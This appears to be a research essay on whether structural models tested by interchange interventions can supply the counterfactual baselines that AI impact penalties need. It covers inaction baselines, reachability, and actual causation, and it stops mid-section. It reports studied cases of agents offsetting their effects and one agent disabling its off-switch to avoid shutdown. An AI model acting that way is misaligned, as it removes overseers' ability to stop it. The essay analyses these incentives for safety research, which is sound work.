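# Whether causal abstractions tested on observed states can be trusted for the counterfactuals that impact measures need

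## World models, structural models and how their agreement is tested

In machine learning, a world model is a neural network that predicts an environment's next state from its current state and an action. Engineers train such networks on records of an agent at work, and the agent can then try actions on the network before taking one in reality. The predictions depend on millions of numerical weights, and nobody can tell from reading them which things in the environment depend on which. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover intelligible algorithms from trained networks, therefore look for a structural model, a much smaller description of the network made up of named variables and equations that connect them.

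Such a description might be useful in AI safety. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's actions changed the world relative to a baseline. Designers usually subtract it from the agent's reward so that the agent doesn't gain by causing needless damage while pursuing its goal. The measure is meant to capture the change the agent caused, so the baseline is often what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes of the literature on side effects.

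That course of events never took place, so something has to predict it. A structural model taken from the agent's own world model could make the prediction in a form people can inspect. No published experiment appears to have built the whole chain, from network to tested structural model to penalty. The parts exist separately, and the tests come from work on other problems.

### Three layers and two gaps

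*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) uses the example of a robot at a table with a red block, a blue block and a goal region. The first layer is the environment, which consists of the table and the blocks with their actual friction and weight. The second is a world model, trained on the robot's camera images and past pushes, that predicts the next image or a compressed version of it. The third would be a structural model of that network. It might contain variables for contact and for the positions of the gripper and the two blocks, with an equation under which the red block moves by the length of the push if there is contact and otherwise stays where it is.

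The term "world model" has more than one meaning. In reinforcement learning, it means the network that makes the predictions. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) uses it for a simplified picture of the world that a simple function can extract from inside a network, and points out that the networks called world models in reinforcement learning need not contain such a picture. The paper also leaves the effects of actions to later work. An impact measure needs those effects, so the reinforcement-learning meaning fits here.

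Between the environment and the world model lies a gap in accuracy. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, state exactly what it would take to close it. Let *f* be the true rule by which the environment moves from one state to the next, *g* the rule the network has learned, and *r* the map from a true state to the network's internal state. The network is accurate if

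g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a)) for every state s and action a.

Encoding the current state and then having the network predict the next one must give the same result as running the environment for one step and then encoding the resulting state. In addition, *r* must never merge two different states into one.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three well-known designs (DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM) on three deliberately simple control tasks, and none satisfied the condition. On CartPole, a simulated pole hinged to a moving cart, the predictions of networks trained on images diverged from the actual trajectory within 30 control steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Some of the agents still earned high rewards, so good task performance is poor evidence of an accurate world model. The two researchers call a network that meets their condition "faithful", which can be confusing because interpretability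 researchers use the word for something else.

Fidelity is the agreement between the structural model and the neural network. Either fidelity or the network's accuracy can fail without the other. If the robot's network has learned that blocks slide twice as far as they really do, a structural model with perfect fidelity will contain the same mistake. A network may also predict what happens on the table very well while the structural model misdescribes how the network makes those predictions.

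The standard test of a structural model, the interchange intervention, compares that model with the network and does not involve the environment. A world model can therefore be wrong about the world even when its structural model scores perfectly, so its accuracy has to be tested separately. *RolloutFaith* (2026), a paper on auditing visual world models, lists several tests of accuracy, including one, which it credits to Vakalis, that checks whether the same change to the environment has the same effect in real and imagined trajectories. An impact estimate computed from a structural model inherits any mismatch between that model and the network, and any mismatch between the network and the environment.

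### Structural models and causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides the formal theory. A structural model consists of variables, the possible values of each, and an equation for each that fixes its value given the values of others. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations with a constant. To find out what would have happened to the red block without contact, one replaces the equation for contact with "no contact" and solves the remaining equations as before. Unlike a table of correlations, a structural model yields answers about changes imposed from outside.

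A neural network fits the same definition. Its neurons are the variables, its weights determine the equations, and an intervention overwrites the activations of some neurons during a run. Geiger and colleagues stress that an experimenter can measure and set every variable of a network exactly, which researchers who study weather or economies cannot do.

An alignment map makes it possible to compare the network with the smaller structural model. It assigns each variable in the structural model to a part of the network's internal state, in the simplest case a group of neurons, and translates the values of that part into values of the variable. The map leaves out neurons that belong to no variable. It translates interventions as well as whole states of the network. For example, overwriting the "contact" neurons with a certain pattern corresponds to setting contact to "no".

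Causal abstraction is the relation that holds when these translations never lead to a contradiction. There are two routes from an intervention on the network to a state of the structural model. One can intervene on the network, let it run, and translate the resulting state. Or one can translate the intervention and carry it out in the structural model. The structural model is a causal abstraction of the network if both routes end in the same place:

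τ(network under i) = structural model under ω(i),

where τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and the equation has to hold for every intervention *i* that ω can translate. The condition has the same shape as the one for accuracy, with the network now in the place of the environment.

An easy and common way to check whether a network contains a piece of information is to use a probe, a simple function trained to read a quantity such as a ball's position from the network's activations. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, used linear probes to find that two world models trained on the Atari games Breakout and Pong encode object positions and scores. Intervening on the internal state by shifting it along the directions the probes had found also changed the predictions in a correlated way, which suggests that the models use this information.

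But a variable that can be read from a network cannot always be used to change the network's output. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, trained networks on the board game Othello, on simplified variants of it, and on a small world of moving discs. Probes recovered the state well in every network, but edits along the probes' directions worked less well with each simplification of the Othello rules, and in the disc world they failed for the continuous positions. A structural model is meant to describe the variables that can be used to change the output, so testing it requires editing those variables.

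Brodjian and colleagues judged their edits against the true simulator of each environment, so a poor score could reflect a fault in the network's predictions or in the edit. Tests of causal abstraction use the proposed structural model as the standard instead.

### The interchange intervention

An interchange intervention takes two inputs, a base and a source. For the robot's world model, suppose the gripper touches the red block in the base scene but not in the source scene, and the action in both is a push to the left. The experimenter runs the network on the source and records the part of the internal state that the alignment map assigns to contact. The experimenter then runs the network on the base, overwrites that part with the recorded values, and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The output is a prediction for the base scene as if there were no contact.

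One then performs the same operation on the structural model. Contact is "no" in the source, so one sets it to "no" in the base and solves the equations. In the solution, the red block stays where it was. If the network's translated prediction also leaves the block in place, the two models agree on this swap. If the network predicts that the block moves, either the equations describe the network incorrectly or the alignment map points to the wrong neurons.

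Researchers can use the method without knowing in advance which pattern of activations stands for "no contact", because the source input supplies that pattern. However, the method can only write in patterns that some available input produces.

Exact abstraction is rare in sizeable networks, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of sampled interchange interventions on which the network and the structural model give the same output. Despite its name, IIA measures the structural model's fidelity to the network. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) defined IIA and treats a higher score as more justification for reasoning about the structural model in place of the network.

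### A network that is right on every input

The same 2022 paper contains an example small enough to check by hand. The task is Boolean conjunction, which is True when both inputs are True and False otherwise. The structural model computes this from two variables, V1 and V2, one for each input. The network has two hidden units, aligned with V1 and V2. With True written as 1 and False as 0, the first unit equals 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second unit equals 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs True if the two units sum to more than 1.

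| Inputs | Unit for V1 | Unit for V2 | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, True | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | True |
| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | False |
| False, False | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | False |

All four outputs are correct. With (False, True) as the base and (True, False) as the source, swapping V1 makes it True in the structural model. V2 was already True, so the output is True. In the network, the unit for V1 takes the value 0.45 from the source while the other unit keeps its 0.50. The sum is 0.95, and the network outputs False.

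Four inputs give 16 ordered pairs of base and source, and with two variables to swap there are 32 possible interchange interventions. The network and the structural model disagree on six of them, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 26 out of 32, or 81.25%.

The six failed swaps occur because each hidden unit responds mostly to its own input, but 0.05 of the other input leaks in. When both inputs are True, the proper contributions add up to 0.95, and the sum exceeds the threshold only when both leaks are added. The structural model has no counterpart to the leaks. A swap that removes one or both of them leaves the network's sum at 1.00 or 0.95, so the network outputs False where the structural model outputs True. The missing 18.75% is thus the share of swaps on which someone who reasoned with the structural model would be wrong about the network. The same swaps fail every time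 for the same reason, so this share does not reflect random noise.

The structural model outputs True on eight of the 32 swaps. In two of these, the base and source are both (True, True), so the swap changes nothing. On the other six, the network outputs False. The structural model and the network therefore agree on 26 swaps (81.25%), but in 24 of those both outputs are False. The average over all swaps hides the fact that the structural model is wrong about the network whenever a swap between different inputs should produce True.

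Geiger and colleagues then updated the weights with one training step that rewards matching the structural model after a swap. The updated network matched the structural model on all 32 interventions, and its outputs on the four ordinary inputs did not change. Comparing outputs on those inputs therefore cannot distinguish the original network from the updated one, even though the structural model is a causal abstraction of only the updated one.

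The failed swap set the hidden units to 0.45 and 0.50. Each value occurs on some input, but no input produces the two together, as Geiger and colleagues note.

### Searching for the alignment

The conjunction network was easy to align because each variable had its own neuron. In most networks, a concept is spread over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses another conjunction network to show how a plain swap can mislead in such cases. The first layer rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees, so each hidden unit mixes both inputs, and the network outputs True if the sum of the two units exceeds 1.8.

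With (False, True) as the base and (True, True) as the source, the hidden units are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source. Replacing the base's first value with the source's gives 0.60 and 0.94, which sum to 1.54. The output is then False, but the structural model's output is True.

If the experimenter first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its two coordinates are the two inputs. Swapping the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, which sum to 1.88, so the output is True. The network and the structural model agree on every swap in these coordinates, which shows that the earlier failure came from the choice of axes.

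Distributed alignment search automates the choice. The experimenter decides which layer to examine and how many dimensions each variable may occupy. Gradient descent, the method also used to train networks, then adjusts a rotation of the internal state so that swaps in the rotated coordinates give the outputs the structural model predicts. Only the alignment changes, while the network and the structural model stay fixed (*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026)).

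A learned rotation can raise IIA substantially. Geiger and colleagues trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning that the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The natural structural model of this task computes whether each pair is equal, then compares the two results. Their best IIA for this model was 0.60 when they searched over groups of whole neurons and 1.00 when they used a learned rotation.

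A search this flexible needs checks, and the same paper provides two. The first applied the search to untrained networks with random weights, which perform at chance. The search could not raise the IIA in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, so a good score is weaker evidence when the layer is very wide. The second used BERT, a language model, trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The search found a perfect alignment for a variable meaning "this word entails that one", but a second rotation split the aligned subspace almost perfectly into the identities of the two words. The swaps had given the right outputs even though the subspace encoded the two words rather than the entailment relation between them.

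### Where the test inputs come from

IIA is defined over every pair of possible inputs. Testing every pair is infeasible for anything larger than a toy model, and Geiger and colleagues say that in practice researchers sample pairs at random. The pairs come from a dataset. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how a language model adds, includes the dataset in its definition, under which a structural model counts as a causal abstraction if it matches on all pairs in the given collection. The scores for distributed alignment search quoted above were measured on the data used to find the rotation. Because the result is an average over the inputs and interventions the tester chose, Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, asks that reports declare both choices.

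The alignment map has the same limit. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues construct the map by running inputs through both systems and pairing the resulting values. They leave it undefined for any internal value that no input produces.

For a world model, the obvious dataset is its training data, which depends on the behaviour policy, the policy whose actions produced the data. The support of the data is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that can occur under this policy. A state or pair is off-distribution if it is outside the support, or so rare within it that errors there hardly affect averages such as the training loss and IIA. For example, a case that appears once in a million samples may have almost no influence on either.

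A state can be common in the data even if it never appears paired with a particular action, which matters for questions about inaction. Suppose the behaviour policy has the robot steady the red block whenever it leans on the blue one. Leaning blocks and steadying are then both common in the data, but a leaning block is never paired with a no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step. The state that would follow, with the red block on the floor, may never occur either.

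Kori and Russo give the general rule from causal inference that a prediction conditional on an action predicts what the action would cause only under certain assumptions. One is that no hidden factor influences both action and outcome. Another is positivity, which requires every relevant action to have some chance of appearing in the data in every relevant state. Where the robot always steadies the block, positivity fails for the no-op. The network will still output a prediction for the no-op, and so will a structural model with a perfect IIA on the recorded scenes.

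## Which unobserved situations impact measures ask about

Most impact penalties have the same general form. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁).

Here r is the reward for the task, sₜ₊₁ is the state that followed the agent's action, and s′ₜ₊₁ is the baseline state. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the two states into a number, and the scale β sets how heavily that number counts against the task reward. With a suitable β, a robot loses more by walking through a vase than it gains from the shorter route. An agent told to make an omelette will still break eggs, because the reward for the omelette is large.

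The starting state is the easiest baseline to obtain, since the agent has been in it, but it works badly when things other than the agent change the environment. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it, which makes the starting state unreachable. Under two of the three deviation measures they tested, the agent took the dish off the belt to keep its penalty down. Using the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing avoids this, because the customer eats the sushi there too, but nobody has observed that state.

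### One no-op from the previous state

Stepwise inaction is the inaction baseline closest to the data. It is the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. Only that action is hypothetical, because the agent really was in the previous state. The data contain this case only if the behaviour policy sometimes chose the no-op in that state. The robot that always steadies a leaning block, for example, has no data on what happens when it does nothing.

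*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced this baseline because a comparison with longer inaction can reward an agent for undoing its own work. Krakovna and colleagues built a small test of the problem. A vase travels along a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. If the agent had done nothing since the start, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. The agent can stop the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward.

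This is called offsetting. Five of the eight penalties tested produced it when the baseline was inaction since the start, and a sixth sometimes did. None produced it with the stepwise inaction baseline, because the agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, and gains nothing by reversing the action later.

Doing nothing is a poor baseline for an agent that has to keep something under control. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where a no-op at any moment would lead to a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) adds that a baseline of inaction since the start is no safer if the agent takes over from a human while the car is moving. A baseline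 such as "follow the road" would help, but nobody has a general method for choosing one.

The car example also shows that a baseline can be one step away from the data and still be unfamiliar. A competent driver's records contain thousands of bends, but none that the car entered with nobody steering.

### Long stretches of inaction

A comparison after one step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later. When it breaks, the baseline starts from the previous state, where the vase is already at the end of the belt, so the vase breaks in the baseline too.

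The usual remedy is an inaction rollout, the sequence of states that follows from repeated no-ops. The designer runs one rollout from the state the agent reached and another from the baseline state. The vase breaks only in the rollout from the agent's state, so the impact measure penalizes the action that put it on the belt.

The length of a rollout is a design choice. Turner and colleagues compared outcomes up to the ninth time step. Krakovna and colleagues average over all future steps, giving the state after k no-ops the weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, half of the total weight falls on states at least 69 no-ops away, and an agent trained to do a job will seldom have taken that many no-ops in a row.

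Both rollouts contain hypothetical states. In the rollout from the agent's actual state, the agent acts once and then does nothing, which few agents do in practice. Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent that jumps in such a rollout can't control its landing. They suggest letting the agent's own policy continue after the action. *Counterfactual Quotient Models* (2026) similarly defines effects by changing only the first action, letting a fixed policy choose the rest, and recording which future events become more or less likely relative to a reference. If the fixed policy is the behaviour policy, the later steps should look more like the data than a long run of no-ops would.

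Rollouts can also leave the agent with no incentive to prevent damage it has set in motion. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A rollout predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. But the penalty is the same whether or not the agent closes the door behind it, because once it is outside, the broken vase has become the default outcome.

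### Inaction since the start

The 2020 paper therefore recommends a baseline in which the agent has done nothing since the episode began. In that baseline, the door never opened and the vase is intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door.

Closing the door is also offsetting, but the designer wants it. Lindner and colleagues separate the two cases by their relation to the task. Opening the door is a means of getting to the shop, so the agent should undo its effects. The vase's survival on the belt is a consequence of completing the task, so the agent should leave it alone. A baseline of inaction since the start permits both kinds of offsetting, while a stepwise inaction baseline removes both. Lindner and colleagues propose telling them apart with a causal graph, in which the consequences of the task are the variables downstream of the goal. This would be another use for a structural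 model, and it would depend on the model's arrows being right.

*Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) considers a compromise in which the agent compares a whole plan of several steps with the same number of no-ops. This gives the agent a reason to close a door it opened earlier in the plan, but not to reverse changes from long ago that people may have arranged their lives around.

A baseline of inaction since the start becomes harder to predict as the episode gets longer, because it moves further from the data. After 500 steps, the baseline is 500 no-ops away from the last state it shares with the actual trajectory. Small prediction errors can accumulate over those steps, and so can small real differences between the two trajectories. Lindner and colleagues note that in a chaotic environment almost any action leads to a very different state from inaction, so the penalty is either large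 for everything or, if scaled down, too small for real damage.

### A world in which nobody switched the agent on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, choose the most distant baseline. They compare the world with one in which the AI never started. To give that world a definite meaning, they imagine that the start signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. One of their proposed penalties is

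R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | not X)|,

where V is a list of values for a very large number of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and the maximum runs over all such lists. The AI has a low impact if knowing that it started hardly changes the probabilities.

The designers want to use their AI, so they make X almost certain, which means the baseline is a situation that almost never happens. Armstrong and Levinstein remark in a footnote that people in that situation would probably question their estimates and just try to turn the machine on again. *humans get different counterfactuals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the same two risks, that people take the improbable failure as proof that all their models are wrong and behave erratically, or that they switch the AI on after all. In both cases the baseline no longer describes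 an ordinary world without the AI.

Many papers treat the no-op as equivalent to the agent being off, and Krakovna and colleagues assume this explicitly for each step. The two can differ, because an idle robot still takes up space, and people may walk around it or wait for it. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* distinguishes them by giving the world without an agent its own table of transition probabilities, alongside the tables for the agent's actions. A world model that takes a state and an action as input has no input for this extra table. Its designers would have to substitute the no-op or train on records from before the agent's deployment, which describe an older world.

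### What could have been done after the no-op

A baseline state is only part of the query, because the leading deviation measures compare what an agent could still do from the current state and from the baseline, rather than comparing the two states feature by feature.

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, begins with the reachability of a state y from a state x:

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ].

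N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, E is the expected value, and the maximum is over all policies. With a discount factor of 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of about 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states s in the set S of possible states:

d(sₜ; s′ₜ) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0).

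Suppose there are ten states and no discounting. If an agent could reach eight of them from the baseline state, but only five of those eight from the actual state, the penalty is 0.3. Gains do not cancel losses, because the formula counts any increase in reachability as zero.

Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions instead of a list of states. For each of them, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward an agent could collect if it took action a in state s and from then on did whatever is best for that reward function. The penalty for an action is

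Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|,

which Turner and colleagues divide by the sum of the no-op values so that the units of the rewards don't matter. They count gains in ability as well as losses. If inaction would lead to a shutdown, an agent that avoids the shutdown has gained ability, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so for free. The auxiliary rewards need not resemble anything people care about. In one of the test environments, five randomly generated reward functions were enough.

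Evaluating either formula requires knowing what could happen after the baseline state. In the example of the robot and the leaning block, the red block is on the floor after a no-op, and relative reachability then depends on how many steps the robot would need to pick it up and carry it to the goal region. If the robot has never let a block fall, its data include neither the fallen block nor anything it might do with one, such as picking it up. The "future task" method in the 2020 paper makes this requirement explicit by running an imaginary reference agent from the baseline state towards each possible goal. With an inaction rollout, the calculation has to be redone from each state being compared.

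An impact measure's penalty can depend on what the agent is assumed to do after the no-op. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two time steps. The single auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent remains on. With their default discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch at once is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the definition of Q assumes that the agent would disable the switch on the next step. The penalty for disabling the switch is therefore 1. If a rollout instead continues the inaction until the shutdown, the penalty is 250. In the experiments, the agent without rollouts did disable the switch.

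Most published tests obtained these unobserved quantities in ways that an agent trained only on its job could not. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues used a perfect model of the environment to get the outcomes of no-ops, and the planning agents of Turner and colleagues also had perfect models. Turner's agents without a model learned the auxiliary values by acting at random for the first 4,000 of 6,000 episodes. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) applied the method to SafeLife, a much richer game based on Conway's Game of Life, with a single auxiliary reward. An encoder, a network that compresses what the agent sees, produced that reward and was also trained on random exploration.

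The 2020 paper on future tasks comes closer to the situation of a deployed agent. Its agents sampled the outcomes of no-ops from their own experience, and where they had never tried one, they assumed that the state would stay the same. The results resembled those with an exact baseline. But these agents began by exploring small grid worlds at random, so they had probably tried the no-op in most places that mattered. The assumption that nothing changes would be false for an object on a moving belt. These experiments are good evidence about which baselines create bad incentives when the baseline is known, but they provide little evidence about a baseline predicted by a network trained only on competent work.

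### Keeping chance events the same

Random events cause a problem even if the data contain plenty of no-ops. Suppose a gust of wind knocks over a vase while the agent crosses a room. If the world model draws its no-op baseline at random, the baseline may not include the gust, and the impact measure then penalizes the agent for a vase it never affected. A fair comparison would use the outcome of a no-op under the same gust.

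*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that a world model trained on recorded transitions cannot, on its own, determine what would have happened under a different action. Its example is a choice of heading in an unknown current. The outcome reveals something about the current, but a standard world model doesn't use that information when predicting the result of another heading, and instead averages over all currents.

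*WhatIf* (2026), on robotic manipulation, shows why more data of the same kind would not help. Let U be a random disturbance with a standard normal distribution. In one structural model, the next state is U whichever of two actions the agent takes. In a second model, the next state is U after the first action and −U after the second. Since U and −U have the same distribution, both models predict the same frequencies of outcomes for each action, so they can't be distinguished using records of single actions. Suppose the agent took the first action and the next state was 1.5. The second action would also have led to 1.5 under the first model, but to −1.5 under the second.

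Both papers respond by adding the model's predicted difference between the two actions to the observed outcome. This is right if changing the action shifts the outcome by about the same amount whatever the disturbance. In the example, the predicted difference is zero, so the method is correct for one structural model and wrong by 3 for the other.

An agent that computes its penalty before acting can avoid the question, because nothing has happened yet that it would need to hold fixed. Naiff and Goel therefore call comparing two possible futures causal reasoning, and use "counterfactual" only for past events. Lindner and colleagues go further and propose comparing probability distributions, so that disturbances unrelated to the agent average out. But in the same example, comparing distributions shows no impact in either structural model, even though in one of them the choice of action changes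 every individual outcome.

### The two rock throwers

All the inaction baselines assume that the agent isn't responsible for what would have happened anyway. The 2020 paper says that doing nothing may have bad outcomes, but the agent does not cause them, so they are not its side effects. But theories of actual causation, which aim to explain what caused a particular event, give reasons to think that an agent may cause something that would have happened without it.

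The standard example comes from the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle, yet most people say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused it to shatter.

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives a definition that agrees with them. In a structural model, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

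- X = x and the outcome both actually occurred.
- There is another value x′ for X, and a set of other variables W (possibly empty), such that setting X to x′ while holding W at its actual values prevents the outcome.
- No smaller part of X = x would do.

If W is empty, the middle condition is the ordinary legal test of whether the outcome would have occurred but for the act. W may also contain variables, but only at the values they actually had. *Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes this as a but-for test conditional on some fact about the actual situation.

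The structural model for the rock throwers has five variables. Suzy's rock hits if she throws. Billy's rock hits if he throws and Suzy's rock has not already hit. The bottle breaks if either rock hits. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no. The first four rows show everything that can happen when the equations run normally, and the last row shows Halpern's test.

| Case | Suzy throws | Billy throws | Suzy's rock hits | Billy's rock hits | Bottle breaks |
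|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both throw (actual) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Suzy throws | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Only Billy throws | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither throws | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Halpern's test | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 (held) | 0 |

Billy's rock does not hit the bottle in the actual case, so we may hold that fact fixed when testing Suzy's throw. If Suzy doesn't throw, Billy still throws and misses, and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw does not pass the same test. Suzy's rock actually hits, so we may not assume that it misses, and the bottle breaks whatever Billy does.

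The combination in the last row never appears in recordings of normal runs, however many are collected, because Billy's rock always hits when he throws and Suzy doesn't. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies the same kind of test to Suzy's hit as well as to her throw. The state in that test is even stranger, because both children throw accurately and neither rock hits.

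An inaction comparison uses the row in which only Billy throws. That row describes an ordinary event that a model could easily learn from data. But the bottle breaks there too, so the comparison shows no impact on the bottle. If Suzy were a robot with an impact penalty, the penalty would not deter her from throwing.

The spilled coffee in the car has the same structure. Like Billy's rock, the crash is a backup cause, which would have spilled the coffee if the agent had done nothing. To hold the agent responsible for the coffee while still comparing its conduct with a no-op, we would fix the fact that the car did not crash. We would then be asking about a car that stays on the road through a bend although nobody steers it. Halpern's definition would also allow a comparison with another action, such as a gentler turn, for which the ordinary but-for test is enough. But someone would then have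 to choose that action, which brings back the problem of finding a better baseline.

The verdict also depends on which variables the structural model has. Halpern notes that in a simpler model, with only the two throws and the bottle, neither Suzy's throw nor Billy's is a cause by itself, and only the two together count as one. A structural model taken from a neural network would therefore need a variable for whether Billy's rock hits, and the alignment would have to map that variable to the right part of the network.

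Some impossible-looking combinations lead to bad verdicts. In another of Halpern's examples, an engineer flips a railway switch and a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks meet again further on, so the train arrives either way. But if we hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track and leave the switch unflipped, the train takes neither track and never arrives, so the test counts the flip as a cause of its arrival. To avoid this, Halpern ranks situations by how normal they are and discards any test whose situation is less normal than what actually happened. The ranking has to be chosen with care, because one could raise the same complaint about a perfect throw that misses an intact bottle.

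### Which of these states the data would contain

The table below is for an agent whose data come from doing its job competently, without deliberate exploration. The last column is inferred from the definitions.

| Measure or baseline | What it queries | Would the data contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The state in which the agent began | Yes |
| Stepwise inaction | The state after one no-op from a state the agent visited | Only if the agent sometimes did nothing there |
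| Stepwise inaction with rollouts | States after many no-ops, with and without the agent's latest action | Rarely, unless the agent often stood idle |
| Inaction since the start | The state after as many no-ops as the episode has steps | Only if some episodes consisted of inaction |
| Never deployed (Armstrong and Levinstein) | The world without the agent, including people's reactions to its absence | No; older records show an earlier world |
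| Relative reachability | Every state an agent could reach from the baseline state, and how quickly | In part; routes from unfamiliar baseline states would be missing |
| Attainable utility preservation | The best result for each auxiliary reward after a no-op | Seldom, since the agent pursued a different reward |
| Halpern's test | The agent's act changed while other facts keep their actual values | Sometimes; for the rock throwers, never |

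## How an error about inaction becomes an error about impact

An agent in the real world would have to use its own imperfect world model to predict its baseline and measure the deviation from it. Naiff and Goel make this point and list the behaviour of a misspecified impact measure as an open problem. Experiments have not settled this problem. Krakovna and colleagues, for instance, gave their agents perfect baselines. But we can derive from the definitions alone how far a wrong baseline can distort the penalty, and in which direction.

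### How large the error can be

Suppose a robot has to restore the water supply in a building with ten rooms. Its impact is the number of rooms whose condition, dry or flooded, differs from the baseline. The scale β is 2, so the robot loses two points for each such room. The robot can do the job quickly (A), do it carefully (B), or do nothing.

| Option | Reward | Flooded rooms | Impact | Score |
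|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Inaction | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

The robot picks B. Now suppose the structural model wrongly predicts that room 2 would have flooded if the robot had done nothing. A then differs from the baseline in three rooms. B differs in two, because it leaves room 1 flooded and room 2 dry. The scores become 4 for A and 2 for B, so the error leads the robot to flood four rooms.

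There is a limit to such distortions. Let s be the actual state, b the true baseline and m the structural model's prediction of the baseline. The number of differing rooms is a distance, which means among other things that a detour through a third state is never shorter than the direct route. It follows that

|d(s, m) − d(s, b)| ≤ d(b, m).

The estimated impact is therefore wrong by at most the distance between the predicted and the true baseline. In the example, that distance is one room, and the estimate is one room too low for A and one room too high for B. An error of up to ε in each impact can change the difference between two scores by as much as 2βε. The correct scores here differ by 2, so the right choice is guaranteed only if the average error is below half a room.

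The distance between the two baselines has two possible origins. Let n be the world model's own prediction for inaction, translated into the same ten variables. Then

d(b, m) ≤ d(b, n) + d(n, m).

The term d(b, n) is the world model's inaccuracy about inaction, and d(n, m) is the structural model's lack of fidelity to the network. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) concerns only the second term. The two errors can offset each other. If room 2 would stay dry under inaction, but the network predicts a flood and the structural model fails to match that prediction and leaves the room dry, the impact estimate is correct despite both errors. If the agent also predicts the outcome of its own action, the error in that prediction adds another term to the bound.

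Relative reachability isn't a distance, because it ignores gains, but a similar bound holds. The error in the penalty is at most the average error in the baseline's reachability values. Attainable utility preservation starts with a distance between two lists of attainable rewards, but Turner and colleagues divide it by the total for the no-op, so a baseline error affects both the distance and the divisor. If an auxiliary reward is worth 8 after the action and 10 after a no-op, the penalty is 2/10, or 0.2. If the model underestimates the no-op value as 5, the penalty becomes 3/5, or 0.6.

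### Which way the error goes

Suppose the predictions of the robot's world model don't depend on the action. A network can come close to this without a large training error if the robot nearly always does the same thing in a given state, because the state is then enough to predict what happens next. If the robot uses the network for both sides of the comparison, A, B and inaction all have the same predicted outcome. Every computed impact is 0, the scores are 10, 6 and 0, and A wins. A structural model with no connection between the action and the rooms would be perfectly faithful to this network, so a perfect IIA would not reveal the error.

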